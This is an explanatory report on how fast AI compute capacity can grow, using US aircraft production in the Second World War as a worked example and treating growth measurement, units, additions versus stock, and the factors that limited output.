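# Historical industrial ramp-up rates as a guide to how fast AI compute can scale

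## What AI compute capacity is and how its growth is counted

AI compute capacity is the amount of arithmetic that the world's specialized AI chips can perform each second. Developers need it for training, which fits a model to large quantities of data, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users. The research organization Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and that AI data centers then had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Leaders at most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get.

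How fast AI compute can grow depends on factories, building sites and power plants. To estimate the pace, analysts often look to earlier ramp-ups, periods when an industry's output or capacity grew much faster than its usual trend. American aircraft production in the Second World War is a common example, and solar panel manufacturing is a recent one. To compare such a case with AI, analysts first need to know what they are counting.

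### From silicon wafer to electricity supply

The AI chip supply chain begins with wafer makers, who grow silicon in furnaces and slice it into polished discs, usually 300 millimeters across. A fabrication plant, or fab, then builds circuits on each wafer layer by layer, in hundreds of steps. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains this process in detail. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. Memory makers, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Packaging plants cut the wafers into separate chips, or dies, discard the faulty ones and join the good ones to the memory in a single package. This joining step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS.

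Assemblers mount the packaged chips on boards, combine the boards with ordinary processors and network links to make servers, and fit the servers into racks. A data center supplies the racks with power and cooling. One current Nvidia rack holds 72 AI chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical non-AI rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Power stations and the grid provide the electricity, and some sites run their own gas turbines.

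A working AI chip needs every one of these stages. Suppose that in some year fabs can make dies for 10 million chips, memory makers can equip 8 million, and data centers have room and power for 6 million. Only 6 million chips go into service, and doubling fab output would not raise that number. The limiting input is the material, machine, skill or permit whose supply grows too slowly and so limits total output. In this example it is powered floor space. Evidence is needed to identify the limiting input for AI in practice, and it can change from year to year.

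The stages also differ in lead time, the time from committing money to having usable capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which draws on satellite images and permits, the largest data centers now go from empty land to operation in under two years. IAPS reports that designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, before manufacturing begins.

### Four units for the same growth

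Computing speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. An A100, the Nvidia chip on which OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, performs around 300 trillion operations per second. Because such large numbers are hard to picture and chips differ widely in speed, analysts often convert to H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents.

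That figure comes from specifications, and real work can run faster or slower than they suggest, sometimes by a large margin. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold.

Megawatts measure the electrical power that the equipment can draw, so the figure depends on which equipment is counted. For example, 100,000 chips at 1,000 watts each need 100 megawatts. Using ratios that Epoch AI derived mainly from Nvidia's reference designs, the complete servers need 153 megawatts, all the computing equipment together needs 174 (the IT power), and the whole facility, including cooling and electrical losses, needs 244. Comparing one source's chip power with another's facility power would therefore show 2.4-fold growth even if nothing had been built. Epoch AI ranks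 sites by IT power. On that basis, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest AI data center in November 2026, the New Carlisle campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts. These figures are capacities, and a site does not necessarily run at full load.

Measures in dollars also depend on what they include. Epoch AI's chip database counts what buyers pay for chips but leaves out servers and buildings. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, counts the whole campus and estimates about $41 billion per gigawatt. In that estimate, a 200-megawatt site costs $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for additional power infrastructure. The chips can't run without that power infrastructure, even though it is only about 5% of the cost, so an input's share of the cost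 is a poor guide to its importance. Dollar figures also rise when sellers raise prices, even if nobody builds more capacity.

A hypothetical example shows how much measured growth can depend on the unit used. In its first year, a company installs 100,000 chips, each with the computing power of one H100, drawing 1,000 watts and costing $30,000. The next year it installs 150,000 chips of a new model, each with the computing power of two H100s, drawing 1,400 watts and costing $45,000. The growth factor is the number by which a quantity is multiplied in one year.

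| What the company installs | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 |
| Power of the chips | 100 MW | 210 MW | 2.1 |
| Spending on chips | $3.0 billion | $6.75 billion | 2.25 |
| H100 equivalents | 100,000 | 300,000 | 3.0 |

All four growth factors are correct. The invented prices and wattages are also fairly realistic. Epoch AI finds that computation per dollar has improved by roughly 30% a year and that the power drawn per dollar of chips has stayed about level.

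OpenAI's growth rate also depends on the unit used. The company disclosed data center capacity of about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which is roughly a tripling each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the same fleet quadrupled each year in H100 equivalents, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers over 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year while their power needs and hardware costs doubled each year. Compounded over six years, those rates multiply performance by about 240 and power by 64.

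The top rows of the table, which cover the number of chips and the power to run them, matter most for a comparison with industrial history, because historical records show how fast factories raised their output and utilities added megawatts. The last row also includes better chip design, which doubled the work per chip in the example without any extra factory. Comparing its growth factor of 3.0 with a historical growth factor in units produced would therefore overstate AI's growth relative to the older industry. The like-for-like figure is 1.5.

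### Additions and stock

Additions are what an industry newly makes or installs in a period, and the stock is everything in use at a given moment. Both are commonly called "capacity", but they can grow at very different rates. For example, a world might begin with 1 million H100 equivalents and double its additions every year until year 4. Additions might then level off, and fall by half in year 6.

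| Year | Additions (millions) | Growth factor | Stock at year's end (millions) | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.0 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.0 | 16 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.0 | 24 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 28 | 1.17 |

Up to year 4, both columns show the same growth rate. If additions have grown by a constant factor *g* for a long time and nothing has worn out, the stock equals the latest year's additions times 1 + 1/*g* + 1/*g*² + …, which sums to *g*/(*g* − 1). With *g* = 2, for example, the stock is always twice the latest additions. Because this multiple is fixed, the stock and the additions grow at the same rate. When *g* changes, the multiple changes too, and the two rates diverge. In year 5, chipmakers' output stops growing, but the stock still grows by half. In year 6, the stock grows even though output falls sharply.

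When an old industry suddenly speeds up, by contrast, its annual additions grow faster than its stock. If a country has 100 power plants and builds 5 in one year and 20 in the next, its additions quadruple in the second year, while its stock grows by 19%. The starting base, which is the size of an industry when its ramp-up begins, is therefore important. A very young industry has so little stock that a single year's production can multiply it several times over.

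In 2025, AI compute was close to the steady case, in which the stock and annual additions grow by the same factor. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled that year, while additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. Even if additions kept growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, the stock would grow by a factor of 2.8 in 2026 and by closer to 2.7 each year after that, so a forecast of continued tripling would be too high.

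The stock also depends on whether chips are counted at delivery or only once they are running. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. If a chip takes one quarter to go into service, about 16 million of these were running, and if it takes two quarters, about 12 million were. A constant delay makes the stock smaller but, under steady growth, does not change its growth factor. If the delay lengthens, for instance because data centers are not ready, working compute grows more slowly even if chip sales keep growing at the same rate.

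The other choice is whether to subtract retired chips. Epoch AI does not, reasoning that recent shipments make up most of the total anyway. With an annual growth factor of 3, the last two years' additions are 89% of everything ever shipped, so the resulting error is small. Ignoring retirements would be a serious error for an industry that grows by a few percent a year and spends much of its effort replacing old capacity.

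Factories are also a stock, and what they produce in a year is part of that year's additions to compute. A chip industry that runs its existing plants at full capacity therefore produces flat additions, as in year 5. To keep additions doubling by volume alone, it must double its manufacturing capacity each year or divert capacity from other customers. Little is left to divert, because the four largest AI chip designers already took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply (by value) in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

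### The question and the steps of an answer

How fast can the physical side of AI grow if demand is extreme and money is plentiful? Plentiful money is partly an assumption. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic's buildout, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers. But Van Nieuwerburgh expects the capital spending of five large technology companies to exceed $800 billion in 2026 and to pass their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Setting the financial limit aside helps identify the limits that would remain even if investors paid for everything. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes one such limit, arguing that larger projects take longer from start to use, whatever the budget.

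The simplest way to estimate how fast AI compute can grow is to extend the recent trend. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions to capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. But this trend covers only two or three years, and part of the growth came from production capacity that once served other products. It is therefore weak evidence of how fast compute can grow when suppliers must build nearly everything new. Another way is to calculate the maximum growth rate from what industries must buy from one another. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses government input-output tables, which list these purchases, to calculate how fast the economy's physical capital could reproduce itself once machines had replaced human labor. The result is a maximum for given production methods, and real firms may fall well short of it.

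Past ramp-ups provide what both approaches lack, which is cases where firms or governments badly wanted something, paid for it and ran into obstacles. These included permits, strikes and botched designs, which no input-output table lists. The comparison has been part of the AI debate for some time. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, described AI's future as an industrial mobilization and opened with Niels Bohr's remark about the factories behind the atomic bomb. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* used precedent more concretely, with past construction times implying about five years for a power plant of over 3 gigawatts. But Epoch AI expected government backing to change that substantially, partly because priority orders could redirect gas plants that were already on the way.

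That example also contains the main difficulty, which is deciding when a precedent still applies. AI may not resemble the older cases in size: Van Nieuwerburgh projects American investment averaging 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than the canal, railroad or telecommunications booms reached. And the best-known ramp-ups are well known because they were fast. An estimate that takes these problems seriously goes through six steps:

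1. Choose the quantity and its unit, and decide between additions and stock.
2. Calculate growth factors for past ramp-ups on that same basis, with the starting base beside each.
3. Establish for each case who paid, how urgent the demand was and what held output back.
4. Correct for the choice of cases by looking at larger samples, slow industries included.
5. Find the limiting input for AI and its lead time.
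6. Convert the physical growth that this input allows into H100 equivalents, and check the result against AI's actual record.

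## Calculating ramp-up rates that can be compared

An industry that multiplies its output by 100 in ten years is growing more slowly than one that multiplies it by 10 in three. To compare the two, analysts convert each total into an annual growth factor:

growth factor = (final value ÷ initial value)^(1 ÷ years)

The first industry's growth factor is 1.6 and the second's is 2.2. The doubling time follows from the growth factor, with ln standing for the natural logarithm:

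doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(growth factor)

An annual growth factor of 1.5 means doubling about every 20 months, and a factor of 2.5 means doubling about every nine. A factor of 2.5 is growth of 150%, though it is commonly mistaken for 250%. Another common mistake is to count the observations instead of the years between them. A series from 1939 to 1944 has six annual figures but only five years of growth.

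Growth is exponential when the growth factor stays constant, and linear when annual output rises by the same amount each year. A factory that makes 100 planes in its first year and raises its output by 100 each year has growth factors of 2, then 1.5, then 1.33. S-shaped growth starts out nearly exponential and levels off toward a ceiling. The logistic curve is its usual mathematical form, with a growth rate at any moment of *r*(1 − *y*/*K*), where *y* is current output, *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the initial growth rate. When output reaches half the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen to half of *r*. Far below the ceiling, an S-curve and an exponential look almost the same, so early data can't show which one an industry is following.

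### American aircraft, 1939 to 1944

American aircraft production in the Second World War is a good worked example because the government measured it in several ways. The yearly figures below come from *Aviation Facts and Figures 1953* (Modley and Cawley, 1953), a handbook of the industry's trade association. Airframe weight is the weight of the aircraft bodies, here excluding spare parts. Each growth factor is a year's figure divided by the previous year's.

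| Year | All aircraft | Growth factor | Military aircraft | Growth factor | Airframe weight, all aircraft (million lb) | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 5,856 | – | 2,195 | – | 12.5 | – |
| 1940 | 12,804 | 2.2 | 6,019 | 2.7 | 27.8 | 2.2 |
| 1941 | 26,277 | 2.1 | 19,433 | 3.2 | 86.1 | 3.1 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 1.8 | 47,836 | 2.5 | 275.9 | 3.2 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8 | 85,898 | 1.8 | 654.7 | 2.4 |
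| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 | 96,318 | 1.1 | 962.4 | 1.5 |
| 1945 | 49,761 | 0.5 | 47,714 | 0.5 | 542.2 | 0.6 |

From 1939 to 1944 the weight rose 77-fold. The fifth root of 77 is 2.38, so the weight grew by an average factor of 2.38 a year and doubled every 9.6 months. Some sources give a lower figure of 64-fold. That is a factor of 2.3 a year, or six doublings in 60 months, which gives a doubling time of 10 months. The Army Air Forces' statistics, in *Aircraft and Equipment*, begin in 1940 and agree with the military part of this series to within about 1%.

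Measuring output by value gives a similar growth rate. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The American Aerospace Industry During World War II* reports that output rose from $225 million to about $16 billion, which is roughly 70-fold, or a factor of 2.34 a year. Modley (1945), in *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945*, an earlier edition of the handbook, gives $279.5 million for 1939 and $16,745 million for 1944, which is 60-fold, or a factor of 2.27 a year. But Modley's ratio mixes two price bases, because the 1939 figure is in the prices of the time and the 1944 figure values every plane at its cost in August 1943.

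The number of warplanes is the least reliable of the popular figures. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* gives 921 for 1939 and 96,318 for 1944, a 105-fold rise, or a factor of 2.5 a year. The 1944 number matches the official one, but the 1939 number does not. Modley and Cawley give 2,195 military aircraft for 1939, and the general in charge of the Army Air Corps gave Congress a figure of 2,141. *Industry and World War II*, a 1965 article by Harr, the trade association's president, gives 2,250 for 1939 and 900 for 1938, so the 921 may belong to another year or leave out some kinds of aircraft. Starting from 2,195, the rise is 44-fold, or a factor of 2.1 a year.

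Taking the fifth root shrinks such errors. The 64-fold and 77-fold increases differ by 20%, but their annual rates differ by only 4%. The mistake in the warplane count still matters because it changes the starting value by a factor of 2.4. Over a single year, no root is taken, so a 20% error in either figure becomes a 20% error in the growth factor.

The three series also differ because military output grew both as aircraft plants expanded and as they gave up civil work. Civil aircraft made up well over half of all planes built in 1939, but their production had stopped by 1943. Military airframe weight rose 95-fold, faster than the industry's total. The plants' total output, civil and military, is the better starting value for estimating how fast an industry can grow, because the switch between products happens only once.

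### How the start and end years change the rate

The same weight series gives very different growth factors depending on the years an estimator chooses:

| | To 1942 | To 1943 | To 1944 | To 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1939 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| From 1940 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| From 1941 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

The rates fall from left to right because growth was roughly S-shaped. Annual output rose by 15 million pounds in 1940, 58 million in 1941, 190 million in 1942, 379 million in 1943 and 308 million in 1944. Projecting the average growth factor for 1939 to 1942 forward would have given about 2.2 billion pounds in 1944, more than twice the actual output.

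Monthly figures are even more sensitive to the choice of start date. American plants delivered 51 military aircraft in October 1939, 337 in December 1939, and a peak of 9,113 in March 1944. The growth factor up to the peak is 3.2 a year from October but 2.2 from December, although the industry's capacity did not change that much in those two months.

A different weakness of annual totals is that they show turning points late. Annual output by weight was 47% higher in 1944 than in 1943, but monthly output peaked in May, and December's output was 4% below that of the previous December. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, by spring 1944 factories were making more aircraft than the armed forces could use, and production cuts had begun. The 1944 slowdown is therefore weak evidence of a limit on supply. The rate to 1943, 2.7, is a better guide to how fast factories could expand,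 but the later years belong in any estimate of how long such demand lasts.

A growth rate depends less on the endpoints if it is calculated by least squares. *Calculation methods*, from the United Nations trade agency UNCTAD, notes that this method takes every observation in the period into account. The World Bank lists it as one of three principal methods, along with exponential endpoint and geometric endpoint. The formula at the beginning of this section is the geometric one. Least squares fits a straight line to the logarithm of output over time and converts the line's slope *b* into a growth factor, e^*b*. For aircraft weight from 1939 to 1944 it gives 2.5, against 2.4 from the endpoints. The result still depends on which years are included, and that choice matters more here than the choice of method.

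The exponential endpoint method can cause confusion because it assumes continuous compounding. It gives 87% a year for the same 77-fold rise, while the geometric method gives 138%. Both rates describe the same growth, so an estimator who finds a percentage in a source should check which formula produced it.

### What to measure, and against what base

Counting planes treats a light trainer and a four-engined bomber as equal. Irving Holley's history *Buying Aircraft*, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Aircraft production during WWII* (2020), notes that the big bombers needed up to four times as many engines and propellers as fighters, and far more labor and material. American output shifted toward these bombers. Trainers were 45% of military planes in 1940. In 1944 the two heaviest classes of bomber made up 17% of the planes and 43% of the weight. The average military plane weighed about 3,800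 pounds in 1940 and 10,000 in 1944, so plane counts understate how much production grew.

*The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, measures production over the same four years in six ways. The last column shows annual growth factors calculated from the chapter's totals.

| Measure of the aircraft industry, 1940 to 1944 | Total increase | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
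| Airframe weight, with spares | 45-fold | 2.6 |
| Value of output | 30-fold | 2.3 |
| Engine horsepower | 27-fold | 2.3 |
| Number of military planes | 16-fold | 2.0 |
| Workers | perhaps 16-fold | 2.0 |
| Factory floor space | perhaps 12-fold | 1.9 |

Horsepower is the closest of these to a measure of performance, so it is the one to compare with growth in H100 equivalents. The number of military engines rose about 16-fold, while their combined horsepower rose 27-fold because the average engine became more powerful. The comparison with chips is still rough, since engine power improves much more slowly than chip speed.

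The top and bottom rows differ because output grew faster than capacity. Over the longer period from January 1939 to December 1943, the main contractors' floor space grew from 9.5 to 175 million square feet, or by a factor of about 1.8 a year. They produced around five times as much airframe weight per square foot in 1944 as in 1939. Some of that gain came from subcontractors doing part of the work in other buildings, but much of it was real. Factories ran around the clock from the spring of 1942, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944) found that monthly airframe weight per employee rose from 21 pounds in January 1941 to 96 in May 1944. Chip fabs already run day and night, so they have less room for this kind of gain. Growth in aircraft floor space is therefore a closer guide to the pace of fab construction than growth in aircraft output,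 although people usually quote output.

Estimators must also choose between the growth rate in the best year and an average over several years. Airframe weight grew by a factor of 3.2 in 1942, its best year. Five years at that rate would have increased it more than 330-fold, over four times the actual increase. The best year shows what an industry can do briefly, while its new plants are opening and not yet full. For a forecast of several years, an average over a similar number of years is a fairer comparison.

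An industry that starts from a tiny base can have growth factors that no large industry could reach. American military aircraft deliveries rose from 142 in 1916 to 13,991 in 1918, an average growth factor of 9.9 per year. Modley warns that data from before 1925 are good only for showing trends, but the rate would be extraordinary even if the figures contained a large error. Annual deliveries rose by about 14,000 planes over those two years. In 1943 the industry added 38,000 planes to its annual output in a single year, with a growth factor of just 1.8. That increase required much more metal, machinery and labor than the earlier one. Growth factors from an industry's first years are therefore a poor guide to how fast it can grow once it is large enough to strain its suppliers.

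For this reason, the absolute base should be reported alongside the industry's share of the economy. According to Modley, aircraft plants made up 0.3% of the value of all American manufacturing facilities in 1939 and 6.1% at the end of 1944. The industry could grow so fast partly because it began so small and could draw on other industries' workers, tools and metal. If spending on an industry doubles every year in an economy that is not growing, it takes more than five years to rise from 0.1% of GDP to 5%. Spending that starts at 3.6%, the average that Van Nieuwerburgh projects for American AI investment, would pass half of GDP within four years, which is impossible in practice. Spending on AI therefore has much less room to multiply than spending on aircraft had in 1939.

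Share of GDP can mislead in both directions. It measures spending, so an industry whose product becomes cheaper can multiply its physical output while its share stays flat. It also doesn't show shortages of specialized inputs, such as advanced packaging, which can hold back an industry even when its share of GDP is small.

### The record for each case

Six items are enough to compare one ramp-up with another. The right-hand column gives their values for aircraft. The financing shares come from Modley, and the shortages come from *The Production Record*.

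| Item | What to enter | American aircraft, 1939–1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting base | Output or capacity before the ramp-up, and share of the economy | 12.5 million lb of airframes a year; 0.3% of the value of US manufacturing plant |
| Growth factor | Annual average, with the unit and the start and end years | 2.4 by weight (2.7 to 1943); about 1.8 for floor space |
| Years sustained | Consecutive years of growth well above the earlier trend | Five by weight, four of them with output at least doubling |
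| Who paid | Source of the money for new plants and for the product | Mainly the federal government, which financed about 92% of plant expansion from July 1940; British and French orders came earlier |
| Limiting input | Whatever held output back, with dates if it changed | Machine tools until late 1942, then aluminum until mid-1943; experienced managers were also scarce |
| How it ended | Loss of demand, a shortage, or saturation, and what happened to the capacity | Cuts from spring 1944; 1,669 military planes in 1946 |

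"Years sustained" depends on the unit, as the growth factor does. Airframe weight at least doubled in each of four years, the number of military planes in three, and the number of all planes in two. An estimator should therefore take the growth factor and the years sustained from the same series, and should also report the earlier growth rate where a figure exists. From 1934 to 1939 the number of American aircraft grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year, partly because of foreign military orders, so the industry was already expanding before its growth accelerated sharply in wartime.

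## US aircraft production in the Second World War

Foreign governments paid for the first stage of the American aircraft ramp-up. In 1938 Britain ordered up to 250 Hudson bombers from Lockheed. Sources differ on whether the price was $17 million or $25 million, but either was several times Lockheed's annual revenue of $2–3 million. A $2 million French engine order that year rescued Pratt & Whitney from near-bankruptcy, and France ordered another $85 million of engines in 1939. By 1940 the two governments had ordered more than 6,000 planes and invested $72 million in American aircraft factories, and the industry's workforce had tripled in two years. *How to Build 300,000 Airplanes in Five Years* (Potter, 2024) reports an estimate that this investment brought large-scale production forward by about a year.

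On May 16, 1940, six days after Germany attacked France and the Low Countries, President Roosevelt asked Congress for $1.2 billion and called for 50,000 planes a year. American plants had built 2,195 military planes in 1939. According to *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023), a study of wartime aircraft plants, the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to reach Roosevelt's goal.

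Aircraft orders lagged behind funding. A hundred days after Roosevelt's call, Congress had provided $400 million for aircraft, but the armed forces had ordered only 343 aircraft. Existing law capped profits on government contracts at 12%, later 8%, and required auditors to examine each contract before production began. Firms also had to spread the tax deduction for a new factory over 20 years, although the government might need the factory for only three or four. Congress suspended the profit cap and shortened the deduction period to five years, but procurement almost stopped while it debated these changes. Afterwards the government bought nearly all its planes on cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, which repaid a firm's audited costs and added a set sum for each plane.

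Better terms were not enough, because the expansion was too large for the manufacturers to finance and banks were reluctant to lend. The government therefore paid for most of the new plants itself and had private companies run them. Much of the money came through the Defense Plant Corporation, a subsidiary of the government's Depression-era emergency lender. William Knudsen, who had left the presidency of General Motors to work on mobilization, devised the corporation. It built factories and bought machinery, then leased them to manufacturers. North American Aviation, one of its clients, grew from 3,400 employees in 1939 to 23,000 by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and its factory space grew sixfold. By the end of the war the federal government owned about 90% of the country's aircraft manufacturing capacity. It therefore bore the cost of the excess capacity, and later sold many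 plants for a small fraction of what it had paid.

The apparent length of the ramp-up depends on the starting date. Monthly deliveries of military planes peaked in March 1944, 27 months after Pearl Harbor, 46 months after Roosevelt's call and almost six years after the first large British order. Counting from Pearl Harbor leaves out most of the lead time.

### From workshop to production line

Before the war, workers assembled each plane in place, largely by hand. A pound of aircraft cost 30 to 40 times as much as a pound of car, according to Potter. A Ford executive who visited a bomber factory in San Diego compared the work to a tailor cutting and fitting a suit. Planes were hard to mass-produce because they were far more complex than cars and needed much greater precision. A B-25 bomber had about 165,000 parts, not counting those inside its engines and instruments, while a car had around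 5,000.

The first obstacle was incomplete drawings. Small workshops could manage with them because experienced foremen knew the missing details, but new factories with inexperienced workers could not. Nearly every airframe manufacturer had to correct and complete its drawings before other companies could build its planes. Engineers then designed jigs, the large frames that hold thin aluminum sheets in shape while workers fasten them together. They also divided each plane into sections so that many crews could work on it at once.

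Managers also redesigned the jobs, because most of the available workers had never built a plane. Women eventually made up about 40% of the workforce. Managers split the work into simple steps and relaxed tolerances where they safely could. Counterweights on rivet guns let one person do a job that had taken two. Boeing needed more than 140,000 hours of labor to assemble a B-17 bomber in 1941 and fewer than 20,000 in 1944.

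Aircraft firms also passed much of the work to subcontractors and licensees, which produced about 10% of aircraft weight in 1940 and roughly half over the whole war. Refrigerator makers built propellers, and car companies built about 56% of the more than 800,000 engines. According to the official history of the Army Air Forces, which Ilzetzki quotes, aircraft companies disliked subcontracting, and officials began to press them into it in 1940. Many executives later told the economist Tom Lilley and colleagues that it had been more trouble than it was worth because supervising subcontractors took so much of managers' time.

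Even in an emergency, most American planes of the war took two to three years to go from the start of design to the fifth aircraft, and nearly all took more than another year to reach the 500th. Almost every model built in large numbers was therefore already in design before June 1940. If the armed forces had needed entirely new designs, the same money and factories would have produced far fewer planes by 1944.

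### Willow Run

Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan is the best-known attempt to build bombers the way car companies built cars. Ford broke ground in April 1941 and planned to make the B-24, a four-engined bomber designed by Consolidated Aircraft. Ford's engineers found that drawings existed for only about 80% of the plane and often contradicted one another. They redrew the whole aircraft, turning 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000 that inexperienced workers could follow.

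The first Ford-built bomber left the Willow Run plant in September 1942, about 17 months after groundbreaking, but steady production took much longer. Potter judges that the plant produced virtually nothing in its first two years. Workers left almost as fast as Ford could hire them, and in the worst periods half the workforce quit in a single month. At one point the government considered taking over the plant. Many established aircraft companies reached volume production faster than Ford, even though Ford had far more experience with mass production.

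By spring 1944, three years after groundbreaking, Willow Run was completing about one bomber per working hour, with very little labor per plane. Ford delivered roughly 6,800 complete aircraft during the war. But by the time the plant was running well, the Army wanted the larger, longer-range B-29 instead.

Willow Run's floor space was a poor measure of its capacity in 1942. A forecaster who assumed full output once the plant had walls and machines would have been more than a year too early. Ford's method relied on specialized tools and a fixed sequence of operations, which make each unit cheap but take longer to prepare and are hard to change when the customer wants something different.

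### Missed targets and unfinished planes

After Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt raised the targets to 60,000 planes in 1942 and 125,000 in 1943. The industry built 47,836 and 85,898, or 80% and 69% of those targets. Forecasters who treated the targets as predictions would have greatly overestimated output, even in one of the best-known industrial mobilizations. Roosevelt had originally called for 50,000 planes a year. Output nearly reached that figure in 1942 and easily passed it in 1943, about three years after he announced it.

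The production figures also include planes that weren't ready for combat. Designs changed constantly as pilots reported faults and engineers found improvements. The B-29 went through 900 changes before large-scale production began. Stopping a production line for every change would have reduced output too much, so factories kept building a standard version and flew the finished planes to modification centers, where other workers made the latest changes. The country eventually had 20 of these centers.

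Work at the modification centers was extremely inefficient. Fitting a part that took minutes on the factory line could take hundreds of hours on a finished plane, often outdoors under a tarpaulin. In one case, workers spent 8,000 hours modifying an aircraft that had taken 9,000 hours to build. The centers took an estimated 25% to 50% of the labor that went into military aircraft. If that range is right, a usable plane required about 1.3 to 2 times as much labor as the factory figures show.

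### Productivity when demand rises

Ilzetzki asks how much of the aircraft plants' productivity gain came from the pressure of demand. The study uses monthly reports that manufacturers had to file with the Army Air Forces. The reports cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, in 204 plant-model combinations that Ilzetzki calls production lines. Plants reported the hours of labor in the last plane they delivered each month, the floor space in use and the length of their shifts.

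Officials sent orders to the plants they expected to perform well, so higher productivity would lead to higher demand rather than the reverse. A simple comparison between busy and less busy plants would therefore mislead. Ilzetzki found clear signs of this selection, since the production lines that accumulated the most output had already been more productive a year earlier.

To get around the problem, Ilzetzki used changes in military strategy. The armed forces wanted more bombers in 1943, for example, because of how they planned to fight, and not because one particular bomber plant had improved. The study therefore predicts demand for each production line from the output of all *other* lines making the same broad type of plane, such as bombers, fighters or trainers. It then estimates

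change in log productivity after *h* months = *β*ₕ × log of predicted demand + controls

The controls account for lasting differences between production lines, events that affected all lines in the same month, and each line's output over the previous six months. The coefficient *β*ₕ is the percentage by which productivity rises when demand rises by 1%.

If a production line received 1% more demand than others, its output per hour of labor rose by about a third of a percent more within 12 months. Ilzetzki found a similar result when counting floor space as well as labor. The estimate is sensitive to the method, though, since Ilzetzki's 2021 presentation of an earlier version of the study put the effect at 0.2%.

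Productivity rose most in plants that were already near capacity. In plants that started with above-average use of their buildings and machines, output per hour rose 1.6 times as much as in other plants, and output per unit of labor and floor space combined rose twice as much. Ilzetzki argues that a plant with idle capacity can meet new orders by running longer, while a full plant has to find better methods. The full plants sent more work to outside workshops, and they made up nearly all of the plants that adopted mass-production methods.

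If the one-third figure also holds for large changes, which the study doesn't test, doubling a line's demand would raise output per hour by about 26%. The plant would still need about 59% more labor to double its output, so most of the growth would come from added inputs. Industry totals from January 1942 onward show a similar pattern when output is measured by the number of planes. Hours worked and floor space each grew about 2.5-fold, while the number of planes grew 3.5-fold. When output is measured by weight, however, productivity contributed at least as much as the extra labor and space.

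Some of this gain came from aircraft makers moving from handwork to production lines, a transition chip factories made long ago. The gains were also large partly because the first wartime planes took so much labor. Across American manufacturing, productivity was lower at the end of the war than in 1941. However, economists have found similar learning effects in wartime shipbuilding and truck production, which were more mature industries. It is therefore reasonable to expect chipmakers to get somewhat more output from factories already at capacity under extreme demand, but the aircraft results are too specific to estimate how much.

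### Conversion and new capacity

An industry can ramp up by converting existing capacity, which is usually faster but can happen only once, or by building new capacity. It is difficult to tell the two apart in the aircraft figures. Car companies accounted for 56% of engine production, but most of the equipment they used was new. When Ford began making Pratt & Whitney engines, its existing tools could do only 10% of the job. Willow Run was run by a car company, but the factory was entirely new.

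The car industry mainly contributed people and knowledge. It supplied managers who understood mass production, engineers who could design tools, and a network of suppliers. Aircraft plants also drew workers from the rest of the economy. The airframe industry employed 59,000 people in 1940 and 939,000 in 1943, with another 339,000 building engines.

The buildings and machines, by contrast, were mostly new. Floor space for making aircraft engines rose from 1.7 million square feet to 75 million by the end of the war, and a single large plant had more space than the whole prewar engine industry. Builders finished some factories in as little as 30 days, but construction was only part of the lead time. In Ilzetzki's data, spending on structures most closely matched the floor space in use nine months later.

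The closest AI equivalent to conversion is moving packaging lines and memory production from other products to AI chips, and there is little of either left to move. Further growth in these inputs depends mainly on new plants and higher output from existing ones.

### Artillery shells and missiles since 2022

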